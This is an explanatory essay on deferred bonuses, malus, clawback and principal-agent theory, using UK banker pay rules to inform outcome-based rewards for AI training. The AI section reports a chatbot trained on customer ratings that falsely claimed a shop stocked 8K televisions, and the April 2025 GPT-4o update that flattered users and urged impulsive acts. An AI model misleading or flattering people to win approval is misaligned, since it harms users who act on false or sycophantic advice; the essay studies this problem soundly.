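# Deferred pay, clawbacks and scoring rules as precedents for rewarding AI systems on outcomes

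## Paying for results that are known only later

Outcome-grounded reward is pay, or a training signal for an AI system, that depends on what happens after the work is done. Approval-based feedback depends instead on what an evaluator thinks of the work at the time. Suppose a customer in an electronics shop wants a television with 8K resolution. The shop has none, but the adviser says that two of its sets are 8K, and the customer happily buys one. The customer would rate the adviser highly that day, but probably not after a year with the wrong television. If the adviser had admitted that the shop had no 8K sets, the first rating might have been lower and the later one higher. The example is adapted from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which reports that a shopping chatbot trained on end-of-conversation ratings from simulated customers made the same false claim about 8K sets.

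The horizon is the time between an action and the scoring of its result. A longer horizon lets scorers learn more about the result, but it also makes someone wait longer. Economists have a well-developed theory of this tradeoff.

### Hidden effort and the limits on pay

The theory starts from the principal-agent problem. A principal (an employer, a client, a bank's shareholders) hires an agent to act on the principal's behalf, but cannot directly observe what the agent does. The agent may then act in ways that harm the principal more than they benefit the agent. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, defines this as moral hazard.

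The usual remedy is to tie pay to something both sides can see. In the simplest model, the principal observes a result *x*, which equals the agent's effort *e* plus luck *ε*, and promises to pay *s*(*x*). Luck makes this hard because an agent whose pay depends on *x* bears risk unrelated to effort. Most people dislike risk, so the principal has to weigh stronger incentives against the added risk to the agent.

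The participation constraint requires that the contract be worth at least as much to the agent as the best alternative, or the agent will not sign. If *u*(*s*(*x*)) is the agent's satisfaction from being paid *s*(*x*) for outcome *x*, *c*(*e*) the cost of effort *e* and *U* the value of the best alternative, then the expected value of *u*(*s*(*x*)) − *c*(*e*) must be at least *U*. Holmström (2016) points out in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* that the principal therefore ultimately bears the burden of any extra risk or effort in the contract. The same is true of delay, because an agent who would rather have the money now will want more of it if it comes later.

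The other is limited liability, the limit on how much an agent can be made to lose. Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts* studies principals who face a cap on the penalty they can impose. An example with invented numbers shows why the cap is expensive. Suppose that careful work costs a risk-neutral agent the equivalent of $10 and raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%. The agent has reason to take care only if success pays at least $40 more than failure, because a quarter of $40 is $10. A principal who can levy fines may pay $20 for success and charge $20 for failure. That costs the principal $10 on average, which exactly covers the agent's cost. A principal who cannot levy fines must pay $40 for success and nothing for failure, or $30 on average. Economists call the extra $20 a rent, and *Moral Hazard* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016) counts the trade-off between incentives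 and rents among the main ones in the field.

### What a later signal adds

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that adding a signal *y* to a contract improves it if and only if *y* carries information about the agent's action beyond what the result *x* already carries. In one of the paper's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down, so his pay rises with running time. The machine can also fail because of a component he does not control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays him more for the same running time when that component was at fault.

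The proof does not require *y* to arrive at the same time as *x*. Suppose that careful and careless advisers in the shop each leave 80 of every 100 customers satisfied on the day. A year later, 70 of the careful adviser's customers are still satisfied, but only 35 of the careless adviser's are. Satisfaction on the day is equally likely either way, so it gives the principal no evidence about care, whereas satisfaction after a year is twice as likely under careful advice. Statisticians call that factor of two a likelihood ratio, and in Holmström's model the agent's pay should rise with it.

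In his 2016 Nobel lecture, Holmström says that the best incentive pay depends on "lagged information" whenever valuable information comes late. He calls it "clearly unsound" that companies in the 1990s let executives sell their stock options so quickly, and suggests that the waiting periods of 2016 may still have been too short. Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, gives the standard example of a chief executive whose efforts today affect profits some years later, and whose pay should therefore depend on those later profits too.

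The 1979 theorem shows that an informative signal has some value if it costs nothing to obtain and use, but not how much. Waiting a year does have a cost, and by then the customer's satisfaction will also depend on things the adviser did not influence. The theorem therefore gives a reason to look at later results, but it doesn't show how long to wait for them.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, later reached a less encouraging result in the same theory, for agents who have several tasks, of which the principal can measure only some. Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression. The model supports the opponents when the tasks compete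 for the same hours, because a bonus on one task then gives the agent a reason to take time from the other. If the neglected task is essential and cannot be measured at all, the best contract may put no bonus on either task and pay a fixed wage, provided that the agent will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

The extra hours may go to something other than real work. In his lecture, Holmström treats manipulation as another task, one that raises the measure but produces nothing of value. Managers at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. In Atlanta, investigators found that staff at 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 competency test. Both are cases of gaming, which means raising the measured result without making the improvement it is supposed to reflect.

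Delaying payment helps guard against work that looks good at first and turns out badly, but it does much less to correct for a measure that is too narrow. A teacher whose bonus depends on exam results three years from now still has an incentive to neglect what the exam omits.

### The vocabulary of delayed pay

Four terms from banking and executive pay recur throughout. Deferral means holding back part of an award for a fixed period. Vesting is the point at which the deferred part becomes the recipient's. Malus means cutting or cancelling a deferred award before it vests, and clawback means recovering money already paid.

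Suppose a banker earns a bonus of £100,000 for work done in 2026. The bank pays £40,000 at once and defers £60,000, which vests in three parts of £20,000 at the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029. In mid-2028 it emerges that the banker's 2026 loans were reckless. The bank can cancel the two parts that have not yet vested, worth £40,000, which is called malus. The banker has already received the other £60,000, made up of the original payment and the part that vested in 2027. Getting that money back is called clawback, and the bank may have to pursue someone who has spent it.

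Malus is therefore a practical answer to limited liability, because the bank still holds the money and doesn't need the power to fine anyone. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2013), in *PRA expectations regarding the application of malus to variable remuneration*, told the British banks it supervises that they needed such adjustments to align pay with risk taking. The participation constraint still applies, however, because a bonus that might never arrive is worth less to the banker than the same sum in cash.

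### Reward in training a language model

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers it uses to generate text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for the models in ChatGPT. Developers start with a base model that has already been through a long first stage of training, and fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses from people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses to a prompt and one or more reward signals give each response a rating. Developers update the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeat the process many times.

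When the ratings come from human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot rate every response, so developers commonly train a second model on a sample of human comparisons and use its predictions as the reward. This reward is a number used to adjust the original model. That model is not paid, and it is an "agent" only by analogy.

The timing problem still applies to AI systems. A rater judging whether advice was helpful must guess how it will turn out, and Liang and colleagues point out that the advice itself influences the guess. A response that makes the rater too hopeful can earn a higher rating than an accurate one, and training then makes such responses more common, even without any intention to deceive. In their simulated shop, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to them fell. As a remedy, Liang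 and colleagues propose hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving the rating.

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem with real users when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. One of the update's several changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a response. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By OpenAI's account, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. The company called this an early assessment and did not report how much each change contributed, so the episode does not show that the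 thumbs signal alone caused this behaviour.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version. Like the new training signal, the A/B test relied heavily on how people responded to the model in the short run, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had become better at winning approval. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

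That same month, two leading reinforcement learning researchers called for "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates a proposed action without seeing its consequences. Their main objection is that this limits capability, because a system trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. A health assistant's grounded reward might combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, and a language tutor's might be the pupil's exam results. People can still supply the reward if they report a consequence, for example by saying whether a cake was tasty after eating it rather than judging the recipe on paper.

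The argument about teachers is a reason to be uneasy about the exam results. Silver and Sutton's longer list of possible signals also includes profit, sales, visits and likes, and likes measure approval almost purely. As a safeguard, they propose that the system pursue grounded signals while feedback from users, such as how satisfied they are, adjusts which signals count and how they combine. The system therefore still depends on users' approval at the top level, though users have time to notice that something has gone wrong. Silver and Sutton say that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. A reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), strongly disputes that anyone yet knows, even in outline, how to make such systems follow human commands or care about human welfare.

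Some grounded rewards arrive almost at once, as when a system runs code it has written and the program works or crashes. Others are slow however good the AI is. A new drug, for example, still needs real-world trials. Silver and Sutton count that delay as a possible safety benefit because it could limit how fast AI improves itself. A developer waiting for the trial results to train a model might see the delay mainly as an expense.

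Human institutions have long experience with slow results. Banks defer bonuses, and American companies recover pay from executives. Health services tie payments to patients' outcomes. Forecasting bodies use proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. Three questions apply to all of these schemes and to attempts to train AI systems in the same spirit. The first is how people or models gamed the measure. The second is how the designers decided how long to wait before judging results, and whether they had any evidence about when results show up. The third is how large a burden the wait imposed, and whether it fell on the agent who went without the money, the principal who had to offer more to make up for that, or the customers and patients who lived with the results in the meantime.

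## Deferred bonuses for UK bankers

Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, a banker could earn a large bonus on a loan or trade that looked profitable at the end of the year. If the loan or trade went bad two years later, the banker kept the bonus and someone else took the loss. Regulators concluded that such bonuses had encouraged excessive risk, and the UK has since made bankers wait for part of their bonuses.

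A bank's shareholders can profit by paying staff to gamble when taxpayers or the deposit insurer carry part of the losses. Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka (2023), in *Does the bonus cap work?*, explain that this can happen because a bank that is "too big to fail" can expect a rescue, and because deposit insurance may be priced too low for the risks a bank runs. Unlike in the textbook principal-agent problem, the bank and the banker may then both want the risk, so both would gain by getting round the regulator's pay rules.

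Research on the crisis only partly supports this diagnosis. *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the studies. Kolasinski and Yang found that American financial firms whose chief executives could cash out their shares and options sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages and a higher risk of financial distress. But Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that banks whose chief executives' incentives were better aligned with shareholders' interests did better in the crisis. This result is less surprising if shareholders also wanted the banks to take those risks.

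### From three years to seven, then back to four

In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published principles for pay at banks, and many countries turned them into rules. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, describe how the UK did so. From 2010 its largest banks had to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who could put the bank at risk, or 60% for directors and for anyone with a bonus above £500,000. The minimum deferral period was "three to five years", and most banks chose three. Banks had to pay at least half of each bonus in shares or similar instruments, which lose value if the bank does badly.

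A parliamentary commission on banking standards then called for reform, and in 2015 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) responded with longer deferral periods, as the FCA's *Strengthening the Alignment of Risk and Reward* explains. From 2016, banks had to defer bonuses for at least seven years for the most senior managers, five for certain other senior staff and three for the rest. Banks also had to be able to claw back a bonus for seven years after awarding it. For senior managers, this period could be extended to ten years if the bank or a regulator had begun an inquiry within the first seven, according to Markets Media's *U.K. authorities issue remuneration rules*.

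The UK also had a bonus cap alongside these rules, which it adopted in 2014 as a member of the European Union and removed in October 2023. The cap limited a banker's bonus to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed, but did not regulate when the bonus was paid. Much of the research on bankers' pay is about the cap and therefore provides little evidence about deferral.

In October 2025 the two regulators cut the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone covered. It had been seven years for certain senior managers. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) describes the cut as "from eight to four years", because senior managers also had to hold deferred shares for up to a year after they vested.

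The deferral rules cover material risk takers, employees whose work materially affects the firm's risk profile. Chief executives, finance directors and chief risk officers always count. Under the new rules in the PRA's *Remuneration Reform* (2025), banks should also consider anyone among their top 0.3% of earners. They may exempt from deferral anyone whose total pay is no more than £660,000 and no more than one-third variable, and anyone who has held such a role for less than three months. The six large banks that Sakalauskaite and Harris studied reported between about 4,400 and 4,900 material risk takers a year from 2014 to 2019.

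### A £1 million bonus under both sets of rules

Under the old rules, a bank that awarded a senior manager a £1 million bonus had to defer 60% of the whole amount, or £600,000. It could release none of the deferred money until the third year, and £120,000 would vest at the end of each year from year three to year seven.

Under the 2025 rules, the 60% rate applies only to the part of the bonus above £660,000. For a £1 million bonus, the bank defers 40% of the first £660,000 (£264,000) and 60% of the remaining £340,000 (£204,000). The total of £468,000 can vest in four parts of £117,000, starting at the end of the first year. The table shows how much the bank still holds, and could therefore cancel, at each point.

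| Time since the award | Still deferred, old rules | Still deferred, 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| At the award | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| After 1 year | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| After 2 years | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| After 3 years | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| After 4 years | £360,000 | nothing |
| After 5 years | £240,000 | nothing |
| After 6 years | £120,000 | nothing |
| After 7 years | nothing | nothing |

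Suppose the manager discounts future money at 10% a year, so that a payment of *A* in *t* years is worth *A*/1.1^*t* today. The four new instalments are then worth about £371,000, so delay costs the manager £97,000. The five old instalments were worth about £376,000, so delay cost £224,000. Earlier payment accounts for roughly £100,000 of the difference in the cost of delay, and the smaller deferred amount accounts for the rest. These sums ignore interest or dividends on the deferred part and the old rule about holding shares after vesting. A more patient manager, who discounts at 4%, loses about £43,000 under the new rules and £106,000 under the old.

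### Why four years

The PRA examined the time between decisions at banks and the discovery of the harm that followed. In recent years, 70% of adverse outcomes had come to light within four years, but fewer than half within three. That was a good reason to reject the three years that some respondents wanted. One of them had submitted data from selected firms in which many adverse events emerged within that time.

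A curve of discovery times like this would help anyone choosing a horizon, but two points on it leave out a lot, including the size of the losses. If the problems that take longest to surface are also the most expensive, four years could cover 70% of the cases but a much smaller share of the losses.

The other 30% of cases surface after the last instalment has vested. Even the 70% overstates what malus can do, because most of the deferred money has gone well before the four years are up. The PRA's figures imply that more than a fifth of adverse outcomes come to light in the fourth year. By then, the bank in the example has only £117,000 of the £1 million left to cancel, compared with £480,000 under the old rules. (The match is not exact: the deferral period starts at the award and the discovery lag at the decision, so the bank has some extra months.)

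The regulators accept that shorter deferral raises the risk that problems will emerge too late, but they cite several safeguards. They expect banks to freeze the vesting of all awards to anyone under an investigation that could lead to a pay cut. Banks may also cut a banker's other unvested bonuses, including those for other years. Clawback still applies, as does the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals answerable for particular parts of the bank. New rules also require banks to consider cutting the pay of people further up the management chain after an adverse outcome. Banks can also choose to defer bonuses for longer than the four-year minimum.

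The freeze helps only if the investigation starts before the money vests. The power to cut other years' bonuses is stronger than it may look, because someone who earns a bonus every year always has several part-paid awards outstanding. A senior manager who receives £1 million every year would have £1.17 million unvested just after each new award, compared with £3 million under the old rules. The power is also weaker against people who have left. A retired banker receives no new awards, and once the old ones have vested the bank has to rely on clawback. Someone who moves to another bank may have lost unvested pay by leaving, but new employers often replace it in what is known as a buy-out.

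Competitiveness played a large part in the decision. The regulators said the change would bring the UK closer to most other countries with such rules and help its banks attract and retain staff. Sam Woods, the PRA's chief executive, called the changes "the latest example of our commitment to boosting UK competitiveness". The PRA had recently gained a secondary objective to support growth and competitiveness, and the law firm Slaughter and May links the original proposal to that objective and to the discovery figures. CMS's *Less is more* recounts that shortly before the regulators opened their consultation in November 2024, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had also said that regulation had "gone too far".

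The discovery data do not seem to have settled how long bonuses should be deferred. The 70% figure was already available in November 2024, when the regulators proposed five years for senior managers, and they reduced this to four after what the Bank of England calls "industry feedback". They could estimate from the data roughly how much they would miss with each deferral period, but they still had to judge how much they were willing to miss. The PRA acknowledged this when it described the four-year period as within its "risk tolerance".

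Another argument for shorter deferral was that it might make bankers' pay more responsive to results. According to JD Supra's *UK Regulators Propose Shake-up to Bank Remuneration Rules*, the PRA believed long deferral had pushed banks towards fixed pay, which they cannot cancel when something goes wrong. If shorter deferral leads banks to pay more in bonuses again, a larger share of pay will be open to malus, though for less time.

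### Who bore the cost of longer deferral

Sakalauskaite and Harris used the 2016 change to test how longer deferral affects pay. The change lengthened the minimum deferral period for some senior staff and left it at three years for others in the same banks. They compared how the two groups' pay changed between 2014–15 and 2016–17, using the five banks where they could follow people for the whole period. In 2016 their sample included 607 people with longer deferral and 1,121 without.

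Total pay rose about 3% more for the bankers who now had to wait longer for their bonuses, as the participation constraint implies. This suggests that the bank's shareholders bore at least part of the cost of the delay.

The delay alone would not justify a rise of that size. At a 4% discount rate, spreading equal yearly payments over five years instead of three reduces the value of the deferred part by about 3.5%. (Sakalauskaite and Harris give 3.5% as the cost of moving to seven years, but the same calculation gives nearly 7%.) Banks deferred about half of these bonuses, and bonuses made up about half of total pay, so someone moved to five years would lose less than 1% of total pay. Sakalauskaite and Harris suggest that banks may also have been compensating people for risk, since a deferred bonus can be cancelled or lose value if the bank's shares fall.

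Deferral may not have caused the whole rise, or even most of it. The affected group was more senior, and some of its members may have been promoted that year. The Senior Managers Regime also began in 2016 and gave the top group new personal responsibilities. Sakalauskaite and Harris checked for these explanations as far as their data allowed, with mixed results. Staff who moved to five-year deferral, and were not covered by the new regime, still gained about 4% on the unaffected group. But those who moved to seven years showed no significant gain in the main test, perhaps because the method trimmed the highest salaries. When the comparison included only people known to have had three-year deferral in 2014, those moved to five years gained about 1% on those who stayed at three, a difference small enough to be chance.

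The banks also seem to have softened the rule by complying with the longer deferral period but holding back a smaller share of each bonus. Some had been deferring more than the law required. For the affected staff who appeared in all four years, this extra deferral fell from 4.7% of the bonus in 2015 to 2.2% in 2016, while for unaffected staff it fell from 4.5% to 3.5%. The amounts are modest, but one would expect this kind of response if neither the banks nor their staff wanted the rule.

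Sakalauskaite and Harris did not find a shift from bonuses to fixed pay among the people with longer deferral. The ratio of bonus to fixed pay fell for everyone in 2016, but no more for the affected group than for the rest. That counts against the PRA's later view that long deferral had pushed up fixed pay, at least over the two years the researchers could observe.

### What the bonus cap did

The cap is a more likely cause. In a separate analysis of all six banks, Sakalauskaite and Harris looked at people whose bonuses had come close to the 200% limit. The following year, their fixed pay grew about 5% more than that of similar colleagues, while their total pay grew at much the same rate. Only about 4% of material risk takers were that close to the limit. For them, the cap worked against deferral by shifting pay from bonuses to fixed pay, which isn't subject to malus or clawback.

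Removing the cap had the opposite effect on top managers' pay. De Angelis and colleagues compared UK banks with banks in the European Union, where the cap remained. Variable pay per person in top management rose by about 32% relative to the EU banks, while fixed pay fell by about 15%. They found little evidence that the risk of extreme losses rose, but UK banks' shares became more sensitive to the market as a whole and the banks took on more debt. Most of this happened while seven-year deferral was still in force for senior managers, so long deferral did not stop banks from moving back to bonuses.

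### Whether deferral makes bankers more careful

*How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) reports a direct laboratory test of malus by Bank of England staff and a colleague at the London School of Economics. Participants first chose how to invest an imaginary inheritance. They then invested for an imaginary bank and could earn a real cash bonus under one of three randomly assigned schemes. One group earned a bonus in proportion to any gain and lost nothing if the investment fell. A second group had the same bonus with a cap. The malus group's bonus was uncapped, but they received it only if the investment also avoided failure in the next period.

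People on the simple proportional bonus took more risk with the bank's money than they had with the inheritance. Those subject to malus or the cap were less likely to choose high-risk assets. Malus also had no visible cost in effort. In another task, participants could do tedious arithmetic to uncover more investments to choose from. Only 7% of the malus group did none of it, against 9% of the proportional group and nearly 20% of those with a cap, as the researchers report in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*

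The experimenters then made one change, paying a bonus only to participants whose return reached a high target. Every group moved towards riskier assets, and the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. A safe investment that cannot reach the target earns no bonus, so a cautious participant has no bonus to lose through malus.

In 2020, Harris, Tanaka and Soane published a later experiment with 253 participants, which produced a similar result when the bonus depended on doing better than one's peers. Malus and the cap reduced risk-taking when people were paid for their own results, but had much less effect when they were competing. But participants took less risk if the bonus also required their team to avoid a loss.

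Targets and peer comparisons are common in real bonus schemes, so a bank that wanted more risk could use them to encourage it while following every rule on deferral. In a theoretical model by Thanassoulis and Tanaka, described by Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, a bank facing a clawback rule similarly restores the incentive to gamble by making the bonus rise more than proportionally with shareholder returns.

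The experiments involved small sums. They also made malus more reliable than it is in a bank, since every failure showed up in the next period and the bonus disappeared automatically. In a bank, someone has to discover the problem, decide who was responsible and choose to cut that person's pay. The results are therefore better evidence that targets can undo the effect of malus than that malus will work well without them.

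The main study of actual banks is by Kleymenova and Tuna, who examined the UK's 2010 rules. These rules came in four years before the cap, which makes the study more useful for judging deferral. *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2016) reports that an early version covered 2,470 executives at 532 UK companies between 2006 and 2012. The affected institutions became less volatile and less indebted. Chief executives also left UK banks more often, relative to other UK companies and American banks. Kleymenova and Tuna regard this as a loss of talent.

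The version of the study published in a journal in 2021 focused on systemic risk, meaning a bank's contribution to trouble across the financial system. Sakalauskaite and Harris cite it as evidence that the rules made UK banks safer. De Angelis and colleagues are less convinced, because UK banks' contribution to systemic risk fell relative to other UK firms but not relative to banks in the EU or the United States. Banks everywhere were adjusting to new regulation after the crisis, so the comparison with other banks seems fairer, and it leaves the effect of the UK's pay rules in doubt.

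Even a clear result would not have shown the effect of deferral alone, because the 2010 rules also required banks to pay part of each bonus in shares. It also could not have shown whether deferring bonuses for seven years works better than deferring them for three. Sakalauskaite and Harris did not try to measure whether the longer periods made banks safer, because they had no suitable comparison group, other reforms were under way at the same time, and any benefit might take many years to appear.

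## A model of how long to defer pay

The PRA's data show roughly when harm at banks comes to light, but not how long bonuses should be deferred, because deferral also has drawbacks. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) model this trade-off and what happens when a regulator makes a bank defer pay for longer than it would choose to. They find that a moderate requirement can make managers more careful under certain conditions, but a strict enough one makes them less careful.

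### The bank in the model

A manager decides once, at the start, how much effort to put into managing risk. Nobody else can see this effort, but it lowers the bank's chance of failing in each later year. The only evidence of careful work is therefore that the bank keeps surviving. A reckless bank usually survives in the short run too, so the evidence builds up slowly.

The shareholders design the manager's pay, which can include a fixed salary at the start and a later bonus, but no fines. Without regulation, their cheapest contract is a single bonus, paid on a chosen date if the bank has survived until then. Delaying the bonus costs them money because the manager is more impatient than they are. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, an earlier working paper by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2015), justifies this assumption on the grounds that employees find it harder to borrow than banks do. Employees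 also can't borrow against a future bonus without weakening the incentive it provides.

Because lenders expect a bailout, the shareholders do not bear the full cost of a failure. They want some risk management, but less than would be best for society, and they pay the manager accordingly.

### When to pay the bonus

A simplified version of the model shows what determines the best payment date. Suppose the bank fails at a constant rate *λ* per year, so its chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−*λT*). The manager discounts future money at rate *r*, and the employer does not discount it. The manager has no attractive alternative job, so the participation constraint can be ignored for now.

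Some extra effort would cost the manager *k* and lower the failure rate by a small amount *δ*. That raises the chance of surviving to year *T* by about *δT*e^(−*λT*). A bonus *b* paid in year *T* is worth only *b*e^(−*rT*) today, so the manager makes the effort if

*b* × e^(−*rT*) × *δT*e^(−*λT*) ≥ *k*.

The employer offers the smallest bonus that satisfies this and pays it only if the bank survives, which has probability e^(−*λT*). The expected cost is therefore

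(*k*/*δ*) × e^(*rT*)/*T*.

The chance of survival cancels out. Dividing by *T* reflects the value of information. A given cut in the failure rate has twice the proportional effect on the chance of survival over ten years as over five, so a smaller reward is enough. Multiplying by e^(*rT*) reflects the manager's impatience. The cost is lowest when *T* = 1/*r*.

With *r* = 0.2, the best wait is five years. The relative cost, e^(*rT*)/*T*, is 0.75 at two years, 0.54 at five, 0.74 at ten and 2.73 at twenty. An employer who is wrong by a year or two loses little, since paying at four years costs only 2% more than paying at five, and paying at seven costs about 7% more. Waiting twenty years makes the same effort five times as expensive as waiting five.

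A rate of 20% is high, but there is some evidence for it. PwC and the London School of Economics asked senior executives at large British companies to choose between money the next day and money up to three years later. According to Employee Benefits, their answers implied a discount rate of more than 20% a year. At 10%, the best wait would be ten years, and at 4% it would be twenty-five. If the employer discounts too, the best wait depends on the gap between the two rates, as in the formula for this case in a presentation of an earlier version of Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2019).

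### How shareholders redesign the contract

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that shareholders will respond to a deferral rule by changing the rest of the contract, so the rule's effect can't be judged by imagining the same bonus paid later. Shareholders can change the size of the bonus or move some of it into salary, and still obtain whatever level of effort they want. The rule makes some levels of effort more expensive to obtain, much as a tax would, but without raising revenue. Shareholders will pay for more care only if the rule raises the cost of low effort by more than it raises the cost of high effort.

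The manager's alternatives now become important. Suppose that another employer would hire the manager, so the bank's whole package must be worth £500,000 to them today. The shareholders are choosing between modest and high effort. The ratio *k*/*δ* is £1 million for modest effort and £2 million for high effort, since each further cut in the failure rate is harder to achieve. (All these figures are invented, and for simplicity the package is worth the same in both cases.)

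By the inequality above, a bonus worth *V* to the manager today is a strong enough incentive if *V* × *T* is at least *k*/*δ*. A £500,000 bonus therefore secures modest effort if it depends on two years' survival, and high effort if it depends on four.

Now suppose a regulator bans bonuses before year four but leaves salaries alone. Shareholders who want modest effort need a bonus worth only £250,000, because it now depends on survival for four years. They pay the other £250,000 as salary. This costs them £806,000 instead of £746,000. The contract for high effort already deferred the bonus for four years, so its cost does not change. The table gives the expected cost of each contract under different rules, with *r* = 0.2.

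| Earliest bonus allowed | Cost of modest effort | Cost of high effort | Extra cost of high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | £746,000 | £1,113,000 | £367,000 |
| 4 years | £806,000 | £1,113,000 | £306,000 |
| 7 years | £936,000 | £1,373,000 | £436,000 |
| 10 years | £1,139,000 | £1,778,000 | £639,000 |
| 20 years | £3,180,000 | £5,860,000 | £2,680,000 |

Shareholders who would gain £330,000 from the extra care would not pay for it without a rule, but would under the four-year rule. Under a seven-year rule, high effort is a worse deal for them than with no rule, because it requires a larger bonus, which is more expensive to delay. In this example, the rule starts to do harm when the delay reaches about five and a half years. This figure can't be used to judge whether the UK's seven years were too long, partly because UK banks deferred only some of each bonus and paid it in instalments.

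The same two forces operate in the full model, where effort can take any value. A moderate rule reliably raises effort when the manager has a good alternative job. That job then sets the value of the pay package, so the cheapest way to get more effort is to make the same money depend on longer survival. Contracts for high effort therefore already pay late enough to satisfy the rule. But as the minimum wait grows, the cost of delaying large bonuses outweighs this effect, and effort eventually falls towards zero whatever the manager's alternatives.

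If the manager has no good alternative job, shareholders can also get more effort by paying a bigger bonus, so they don't necessarily defer pay for longer when they want more effort. With a constant failure rate, they defer it by 1/*r* whatever level of effort they want. A minimum deferral slightly longer than that has no effect on effort, and a much longer one reduces it. Hoffmann and colleagues show that the result changes with the pattern of failures. Even a slight extension reduces effort if careful work mostly prevents failures in the early years, but a moderate extension increases effort if the effect of careful work on the failure rate grows over time. A regulator would have to know which pattern applied to the people covered by the rule.

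### Why clawback has to reach base pay

Hoffmann and colleagues use "clawback" mainly for what UK regulators call malus. In their model, requiring malus on bonuses adds nothing to a deferral rule, because shareholders who must wait four years to pay a bonus will make it depend on four years' survival even without the requirement. The extra evidence lets them pay a smaller bonus.

In the example, shareholders who wanted only modest effort used the salary as a loophole. They met the four-year rule by paying the manager £250,000 that did not depend on the bank's survival. If the manager also lost the salary when the bank failed, the whole £500,000 package would depend on the bank surviving four years. That is enough to induce high effort, so the bank could no longer hire this manager and get only modest effort. Extending the rule to salaries therefore works like a minimum level of care, though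 the regulator still has to pick the right number of years. It also works only if the manager has a good alternative, since otherwise there is no salary to put at risk.

British regulators considered extending clawback to fixed pay. The model suggests that if salaries rise in response to a deferral rule, the required wait may be too long. Sakalauskaite and Harris found no such response among the UK bankers whose deferral lengthened in 2016.

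### How much depends on the assumptions

The manager in the model is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average value of their pay. *Applying economic psychology to the problem of executive compensation* reports that real executives are much more risk-averse than financial theory predicts. In PwC's *The Psychology of Incentives 2024*, most of the executives surveyed chose fixed pay over a bonus of higher value.

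Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2019) find in *Only Time Will Tell* that if the manager is risk-averse, the best contract spreads pay over several dates and outcomes instead of using a single date, and the performance needed to earn a given sum rises with time. In their 2022 paper, they argue that a deferral rule would still act as a tax in the same way, since it costs nothing to defer the pay of someone who receives no incentive pay, and contracts that already pay late are less affected. This seems plausible, but they support it with a short example and do not solve the regulated case in full. Without impatience or risk aversion to make waiting costly, the employer could do no better than to wait until everything was known. A trained model is not waiting for money, so some other drawback of delay has to set the horizon.

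The assumption that one manager can affect whether the whole bank survives fits a chief executive better than most of the thousands of people the UK rules cover. A single trader may do a lot of harm without noticeably changing the chance that a large bank fails. The bank's survival is then almost no evidence of how careful the trader was, and the record of their own trades would be a better basis for the bonus.

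The manager's alternatives also vary with the job. Traders can move to hedge funds, which the rules do not cover. A bank executive's best alternative may be another regulated bank, where the same deferral rule makes the offer less attractive. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that one rule for traders, managers and chief executives will backfire for at least some of them.

Many bankers have to bring in business as well as manage risk. The 2015 working paper adds the task of bringing in business, whose results the bank sees at once. A bank that badly wants deals may pay part of the bonus immediately for making them. A deferral rule forces it to delay that part, and the bank then finds it worthwhile to make the money depend on how the deals turn out, which increases diligence. If the bank provides only weak incentives to win deals, the rule can reduce diligence instead.

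The model is least sensitive to the assumption about bailouts. The tax argument works the same way if the harm falls on depositors or other banks, as long as the contract designer's interests differ from society's. The conclusion could change if shareholders want to tie pay to long-term results but cannot commit to doing so. A deferral rule might then lower their costs by binding them to that commitment.

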